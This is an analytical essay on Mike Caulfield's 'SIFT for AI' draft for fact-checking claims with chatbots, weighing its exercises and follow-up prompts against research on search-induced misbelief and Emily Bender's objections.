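On the day he published the Slade example, Caulfield also published *Does successful LLM iteration require previous knowledge of the right answer?*, subtitled "Answer: No." In 2023 he had thought ChatGPT suited experts because they could tell a good summary from a bad one. The two positions are partly compatible. A person doesn't need to know who is in a photograph to ask for the evidence on both sides, and chatbots with search now provide sources to compare.

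A novice can also judge a claim by comparing the kinds of sources that support and reject it, without knowing the subject. On the podcast, Caulfield imagined someone checking whether a comet might be alien technology. A good follow-up question could reveal that popular sources promote the idea, while scientific sources clearly say it's a comet. To decide which to believe, the user doesn't need to know any astronomy, only that scientific sources are the better guide here, which is the same kind of judgement that SIFT requires.

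The user still has to decide when to ask again. The simplest rule would be to ask once more about anything that matters, whether or not the first answer looks wrong, and it needs no expertise. But it means questioning right answers as well as wrong ones, and a follow-up can spoil a right answer. Suppose a share *p* of first answers are right, the follow-up fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones, and it spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Asking again improves accuracy only if

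(1 − *p*) × *f* > *p* × *s*.

If first answers are right 91% of the time, as in Oumi's second round, *f* has to be about ten times *s* for follow-ups to break even. Follow-ups that spoiled 5% of right answers would have to fix more than half of the wrong ones. Caulfield's two examples both show a wrong answer becoming right, so they bear only on *f*.

Caulfield reasonably replies that people should not simply swap the first answer for the second. He told the podcast that students should treat it as a discovery when a model contradicts itself. A user who gets two conflicting answers at least knows that one of them is wrong, which they could not tell from a single confident answer. But they then have to choose between the two. Caulfield advises them to stop asking follow-up questions when new explanations no longer appear and the evidence increasingly favours one of them. An expert would be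 much better than a novice at recognising that moment, so experts keep some of the advantage he said they had in 2023.

There is good evidence that people's judgement can get worse when they take a second look by searching for themselves. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (*Nature*, 2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues reported five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their judgements served as the correct answers. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online made them 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

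The second experiment most closely resembles asking a follow-up question. About 1,000 people rated a false or misleading article, then searched and rated it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called it false switched to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false. The effect remained after a wait of three to six months, by which time fact-checks might have appeared. In the last experiment, the researchers recorded what Google showed people and found the harm concentrated among those who got lower-quality results.

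These people were using ordinary search, and nobody had told them to look for evidence on both sides, so the figures don't apply directly to sorting prompts, though the cause may well apply. When only poor sources discuss a claim, a model has little to put in the "against" column. The Times article describes how the BBC podcaster Thomas Germain showed that someone can easily create that situation. He published a blog post that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, citing a championship he had made up. A day later, Google was repeating it. Nobody had written a rebuttal for a follow-up to find, although a careful user might have noticed that all the information came from Germain.

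Wineburg, Caulfield's co-author, doubts that students are ready to notice such things. He told Inside Higher Ed that there was "no indication that students have the prerequisite skills" to check a model's response, a remark reposted by his research organisation, the Digital Inquiry Group. Wineburg and Ziv (2025) gave some grounds for this doubt in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, published in *Education Week* on 15 October 2025. In a pilot study, they showed students a ChatGPT answer with no sources and asked them to evaluate it. One student was impressed that "it touches on everything you could think of to ask", and another praised the detail. Wineburg and Ziv did not report how many students took part or reacted this way.

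Those students were satisfied with the answer they got, so they had no reason to question it with a sorting prompt. Wineburg and Ziv nonetheless cite Caulfield's for-and-against question as a way to get significantly better responses, and they report that a few hours of teaching can make students pay more attention to where information comes from. Caulfield wrote in a footnote to the Slade post that platforms should do more to nudge people to ask again.

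## SIFT for AI: what users must still do themselves

Until platforms start nudging people to ask again, users have to remember to do it themselves. According to Simmons University's *Critical Thinking in the Age of AI*, a report on a keynote Caulfield gave there on 12 November 2025, he realised that most people would neither paste in a prompt thousands of words long nor pay for the better models. He went back to short habits that people can use with free tools, mainly Google's AI Mode, which doesn't require a login.

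### Get it in, track it down, follow up

By that autumn, Caulfield had reduced his advice to three moves, after two weeks of using free tools to check as many online claims as he could.

"Get it in" means pasting the claim into the chatbot along with whatever surrounds it. Caulfield still recommended this in *New AI Information Literacy Videos Released (starring, in part, me)*, a post of 29 November 2026. After trying different approaches on more than 1,000 items, he concluded that for fact-checking it was best to add "the whole messy and irrelevant artifact" and "ask nothing at all". Popular prompting guides, by contrast, told people to cut irrelevant details and put the important information first.

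*What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* gives an example of how pasting a post into a chatbot before asking about its claim can help. Someone had posted that the bowling company Bowlero was hostile to leagues, and connected this to *Bowling Alone*, Robert Putnam's book about the decline of American community life. Caulfield pasted in the post, ignored the reply and asked for the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play. When he asked the same question without the post, the answer was closer to advice on whether to go bowling that night.

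"Track it down" means following links back to the original source. Caulfield told his Simmons audience that a chatbot blends its sources into an "information smoothie", which is easy to drink, but you can't see what went into it. "Follow up" means asking a neutral question, such as one of his sorting prompts.

Caulfield also reported testing follow-ups on a larger scale than with the Slade photograph. While working with Google in the summer of 2025, he ran more than a thousand tests and graded the answers with an "autorater", a program he had built. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average, even "What should a person know about this issue?", and questions about evidence were the most useful. If that's right, follow-ups do more good than harm. But he was looking for gains in relevance and comprehensiveness as well as accuracy, so some second answers may have scored better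 because they were fuller. He didn't publish the scores, and he doesn't mention comparing follow-ups with asking the first question again.

### The four draft moves

Caulfield published a draft called "SIFT for AI" in *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)* on 29 March 2026, the day after he showed it to teachers in Canada. The draft fits the three newer moves into the old SIFT acronym.

| SIFT (2019) | SIFT for AI (2026 draft) | What changes |
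|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop and get it in | After pausing, the user pastes the claim into a chatbot without worrying about the wording |
| Investigate the source | Investigate the evidence | The user asks what evidence bears on the claim, not who published it |
| Find better coverage | Find better sources | The user requests a suitable kind of source and asks about any unfamiliar ones |
| Trace to the original context | Track it down | The user opens the chatbot's links and checks that it represented them accurately |

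The two middle moves changed because a chatbot can summarise what people say about a claim before the user has opened any sources. With a search engine, the user finds out what others say by finding other sources, and Caulfield had chosen the word "coverage" to mean both tasks. In the last move, the user does the job that Caulfield thought models did worst.

A reader who works in science education questioned the new order, because checking the source first had helped science students start on topics where they couldn't make sense of the evidence. This is a serious problem for the draft, since SIFT worked for novices partly because they could judge a source without understanding the subject. Caulfield agreed that the source lessons had been the easiest and had built students' confidence. He replied that the last three moves can come in any order, and that students would now get good sources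 mostly by asking for them, and less by rejecting bad ones. He also wondered whether "Find better sources" was quite the right name.

### Why the source no longer comes first

When Caulfield developed SIFT, a post in someone's feed often linked to a website that the reader could look up. He argues that this is now rare because platforms demote posts with outside links and people on TikTok make claims without giving sources. Investigating whoever posted the claim is usually what he calls "fact-checking the mailman". If you got an anonymous flyer in the mail about oil companies making record profits, you would check the claim rather than ask the mail carrier how much they know about the oil industry.

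His figures come from a study he led of Twitter posts about the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Over three days, the six most-followed news organisations received 112 million views on 298 relevant posts. Seven accounts that existed only on Twitter, nearly all of which shared unsourced information, received 1.6 billion views on 1,834 posts. The seven accounts got 14 times as many views in total but only about 2.3 times as many per post, because they posted far more. The figures support his point about what people saw, though they cover one event on one platform.

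Caulfield also blames paywalls. He used to send students to a small-town newspaper to confirm a local event, but now they often have to pay to read it. This is a good reason to change SIFT, but paywalls also interfere with his new fourth move, because someone who follows a chatbot's link to a paywalled article can't check whether the chatbot summarised it correctly. University students may have access through their library, but most people don't, and the draft offers them no alternative.

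Finally, Caulfield expects that within about two years, most of the links people see will come through an LLM. He calls this "a cultural loss of staggering proportions" but thinks teaching has to fit the web students actually use. The change may be slower than he expects. That spring, Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview on only about one in seven trending searches, although their count left out people who went straight to a chatbot.

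### Choosing the kind of source before clicking

Later the same week, in *Look before you leap*, Caulfield gave what he considered a bigger reason for the redesign. An ordinary search for "vitamin K eczema" returns a mixture of blogs, research papers, product sites and Reddit threads because people who type those words want different things. A reader hoping for a medical association's opinion may land on a page that praises vitamin K and fail to notice that the site sells skin cream. Much of the original SIFT was about getting people to notice where they had landed.

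Caulfield says this is usually a problem of relevance, not reliability, because each of those links is right for somebody. With a chatbot, the user can say what they need before they click. He started with an ordinary question about vitamin K and eczema, then asked for a table of opinions with links to "reputable medical associations and eczema experts". In a different follow-up, he asked for recent journal articles. He then asked whether one of the journals, *Clinics in Dermatology*, was well respected.

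Asking for a table is better than opening ten links to see what they are. It requires no knowledge of dermatology, only the sense that a medical association is a better guide to eczema than a shop. The question about the journal is less reassuring, because the user relies on the same chatbot that supplied the source to assess it, whereas SIFT would send them to Wikipedia. The science educator similarly said that students would still have to confirm that the new sources were what the chatbot said they were.

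### Does chocolate improve memory?

Caulfield ran a class exercise called Chocolate Memory at Simmons and at Trinity in November 2025. It starts with a news story about a study, which most people would take to mean that eating chocolate improves memory. Participants opened a link that gave them a first response from AI Mode, and Caulfield told them not to read it. His rule is to "throw the first response away", because it is meant to give the model material on the topic before the user asks for what they want.

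They then went looking for the study. AI Mode linked to an article on the website Study Finds, which in turn linked to the paper. Caulfield says chatbots often link to a page about a study in this way, so users have to keep clicking or ask for a direct link. Once participants had found the paper, they answered three questions:

- Was it recent? It was.
- Was it a preprint or a journal article? It was in a journal.
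- Did its highlights mention chocolate? They didn't. They mentioned flavanols, a group of compounds found in cocoa.

Next, participants went back to AI Mode with a prompt that left a blank for the claim, which they had to write themselves. The prompt asked the model to evaluate the evidence for the claim, match each piece of evidence to a rebuttal in a table, and rate its strength. Participants could choose a narrow claim, that this study shows chocolate increases recall, or a broader one, that eating chocolate improves memory. The two claims need different evidence, and Caulfield counts choosing between them as part of the lesson.

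Participants then discussed their tables in pairs. One table listed the bitter taste of the flavanol dose as a possible cause of some of the effect, so sweetened chocolate might not do the same. Another row described a long-term study of older adults who had taken supplements rather than eaten chocolate. At Simmons, participants also looked up who had paid for the research. When Caulfield asked AI Mode whether the chocolate industry had funded it, AI Mode found the paper's conflict-of-interest statement and answered no.

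The exercise is a good argument for opening the source. Participants learned from the paper itself that the highlights were about flavanols, before they read anything AI Mode wrote. The table then gave them questions a beginner would be unlikely to think of. But the model also produced the table's ratings of the evidence, and someone who can't yet tell a strong study from a weak one can't easily check those ratings.

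Caulfield reports that the exercise impressed many people in both rooms, and that faculty asked how to put it into every general education class. This response is encouraging, but it doesn't show that students learn from the exercise. He also chose the example, supplied the first link and wrote most of the prompt, so participants didn't have to decide for themselves that the claim needed checking.

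### Caulfield's conditions

His case for checking facts with a chatbot depends on the user doing four things:

1. **Use a model that searches.** It also has to show its sources. A college librarian who tried a similar question on three chatbots commented under Caulfield's post that Gemini gave sources, while ChatGPT and Copilot just gave answers.
2. **Direct it without arguing.** Caulfield told Teaching in Higher Ed that users should be "above" the process, not in it. He compared the model to a drone that maps unknown woods before you walk into them.
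3. **Ask for evidence before a verdict.** The draft tells users to get "organized and sourced information, not answers".
4. **"Get out of the LLM to check the LLM."** Users should visit the cited sources and make sure the model has presented them accurately.

He relaxes the fourth condition when little is at stake. He stopped after one follow-up about Bowlero and told readers they could stop too, since they had already done more than almost anyone else would. He advises going further if you plan to share the claim, if it has consequences, or if it stirs up strong feelings.

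That is sensible advice for people who would otherwise check nothing, but the Bowlero answer shows what can go wrong. According to AI Mode, one busy Saturday of casual bowling can bring in about $60,000, more than a league brings in over 36 weeks. Caulfield found this "striking", although he saw that the comparison wasn't quite fair and that many of the citations were to Reddit. He said he would trace the figure if he were more than idly curious. A reader who stops where he did may remember the figure without remembering that nobody checked it.

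Caulfield expects more of people who share what a chatbot writes. He told Panke that anyone can now press a button and generate five pages that "no human has fact-checked yet", and he worries that people don't realise they have an ethical duty when they pass it on. Small mistakes in something sent to friends don't bother him, because people make those in their own writing too. For anything more serious, the duty is heavy. At the pace of his MAHA project, checking five pages with 30 claims would take ten hours.

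### Bender's objection

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks people shouldn't use chatbots to find information at all. In *Information literacy and chatbots as search* (2024), she argued that an LLM is a statistical model of which words tend to appear together, so any correct answer it gives is "just by chance". This is the weakest part of her case against models that search. Giving GPT-4o a search tool brought its ratings much closer to PolitiFact's, which wouldn't have happened if correct answers were only luck.

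Bender also argued that a system that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people trust it more and are less able to catch its mistakes. The better system makes a tenth as many errors, so for the same number of questions, it can mislead people more often only if they would catch more than 90% of the worse system's errors. That could happen if the worse system were so bad that nobody believed it. People may also ask a system they trust many more questions, including more serious ones.

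Her main objection would apply even to a chatbot that was always right, so Caulfield's accuracy tests can't settle it. In her example, someone types a medical question into a search engine and gets links to a university medical centre, WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. They have to work out how each source bears on the question and how far to trust it, and over time they learn to tell the sources apart. They may also find other people with the same illness. Someone who gets a single answer misses all of this.

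Bender doesn't think adding search and links solves the problem. The summary may leave out something important, which is hard to notice, and it discourages people from opening the links. It also still suggests that the question has an answer and that the computer can provide it.

### How far Caulfield's replies go

Caulfield shares some of this worry. He thinks a fully formed answer cuts short the journey he noticed when he typed "another round". He is happy for a model to go through 100 documents for him, as long as the user still explores and discovers. His exercises restore much of what Bender wants to protect. Students refine the question when they fill in the blank, and the table shows them how different studies bear on it.

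They do this because a teacher makes them. Someone alone with a phone already has a finished summary and little reason to open the paper. They also see only the sources the model has selected. If the person in Bender's example had asked for medical associations and experts, as Caulfield did for eczema, they would probably never have come across the patients' forum.

In *Media literacy is changing*, Kernohan, deputy editor of the higher education site Wonkhe, asks what the model was trained on and what biases are built into its answers. Follow-up questions go to the same model, so they may not reveal a bias that affects all its replies. Opening the cited sources shows whether the model summarised them fairly, but not which sources it left out. An ordinary search alongside the chatbot might help, but the draft doesn't include that step.

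Caulfield's second reply is about cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool and perhaps never learning to do it yourself. He compares it to relying on Google Maps and still not knowing how the streets connect after three years in a town. This doesn't bother him much with maps, but he thinks it's a big issue in education, because students could finish an assignment without learning the facts or practising the reasoning. He suggests using the model as scaffolding until students can manage without it. For example, it might list the main weaknesses of a study for the student to check and weigh.

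The distinction is good, but the draft includes only the first half. None of the four moves covers when a student should stop asking for the table and write one unaided. Caulfield said only that "hopefully, that scaffolding comes down". A teacher could test whether it does by having students evaluate a new study without a chatbot after a term of these exercises, and comparing them with students who learned by ordinary search.

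His third reply is that people will use chatbots anyway, so somebody has to teach them to do it well. He respects teachers who keep AI out of their classes, but he said it would not be a moral choice for him to teach only the old way, which many people struggle with. He told Panke that he doesn't believe in "unilateral disarmament", meaning leaving a powerful tool to people who use it for harm.

This is a strong argument for teaching people who already use chatbots. It's weaker as an answer to Bender, who agrees that commercial search engines have done a lot of harm but points out that replacing a bad system doesn't always improve things. Lessons built around AI Mode may also lead students to use it when they would otherwise have used ordinary search, and for them the teaching could add to the problem.

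### An untested draft and Google's funding

Caulfield presents SIFT for AI as unfinished. In the first version of his March post, he wrote that he was "not sure I am going to adopt" it. He later revised the post to present it as a parallel track for people to try while others carry on with SIFT, but kept the heading "This is only a DRAFT". He wrote that he wished he had the resources to test it and hoped someone would help develop teaching materials for a trial.

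Classroom research supports the original SIFT, but those results may not carry over to the new version. Caulfield says the best SIFT courses he has seen involved about seven hours of teaching with plenty of practice, so showing students a graphic of the four new moves would not be a fair test of the new version. Even for the original, *SIFT* acknowledges that researchers don't know how long the gains last or whether students use the method in everyday life.

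Caulfield says SIFT for AI builds partly on work that Google funded. In the summer of 2025, the company paid to update Super Searchers, its SIFT-based training programme, to cover its new AI search tools. Caulfield disclosed the funding in a note at the end of the post. He wrote that anyone who thinks it influenced him doesn't know "how stubborn I am about this particular topic". He called SIFT his legacy and said that, if anything, he had waited too long to update it.

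Caulfield has a good independent reason to favour AI Mode, since it's free and easy to reach. But he ran his thousand graded tests on a Google product while working with Google, and he used the same product for the chocolate and Bowlero examples. Teachers can't tell from these tests and examples whether the four moves work as well on other chatbots.
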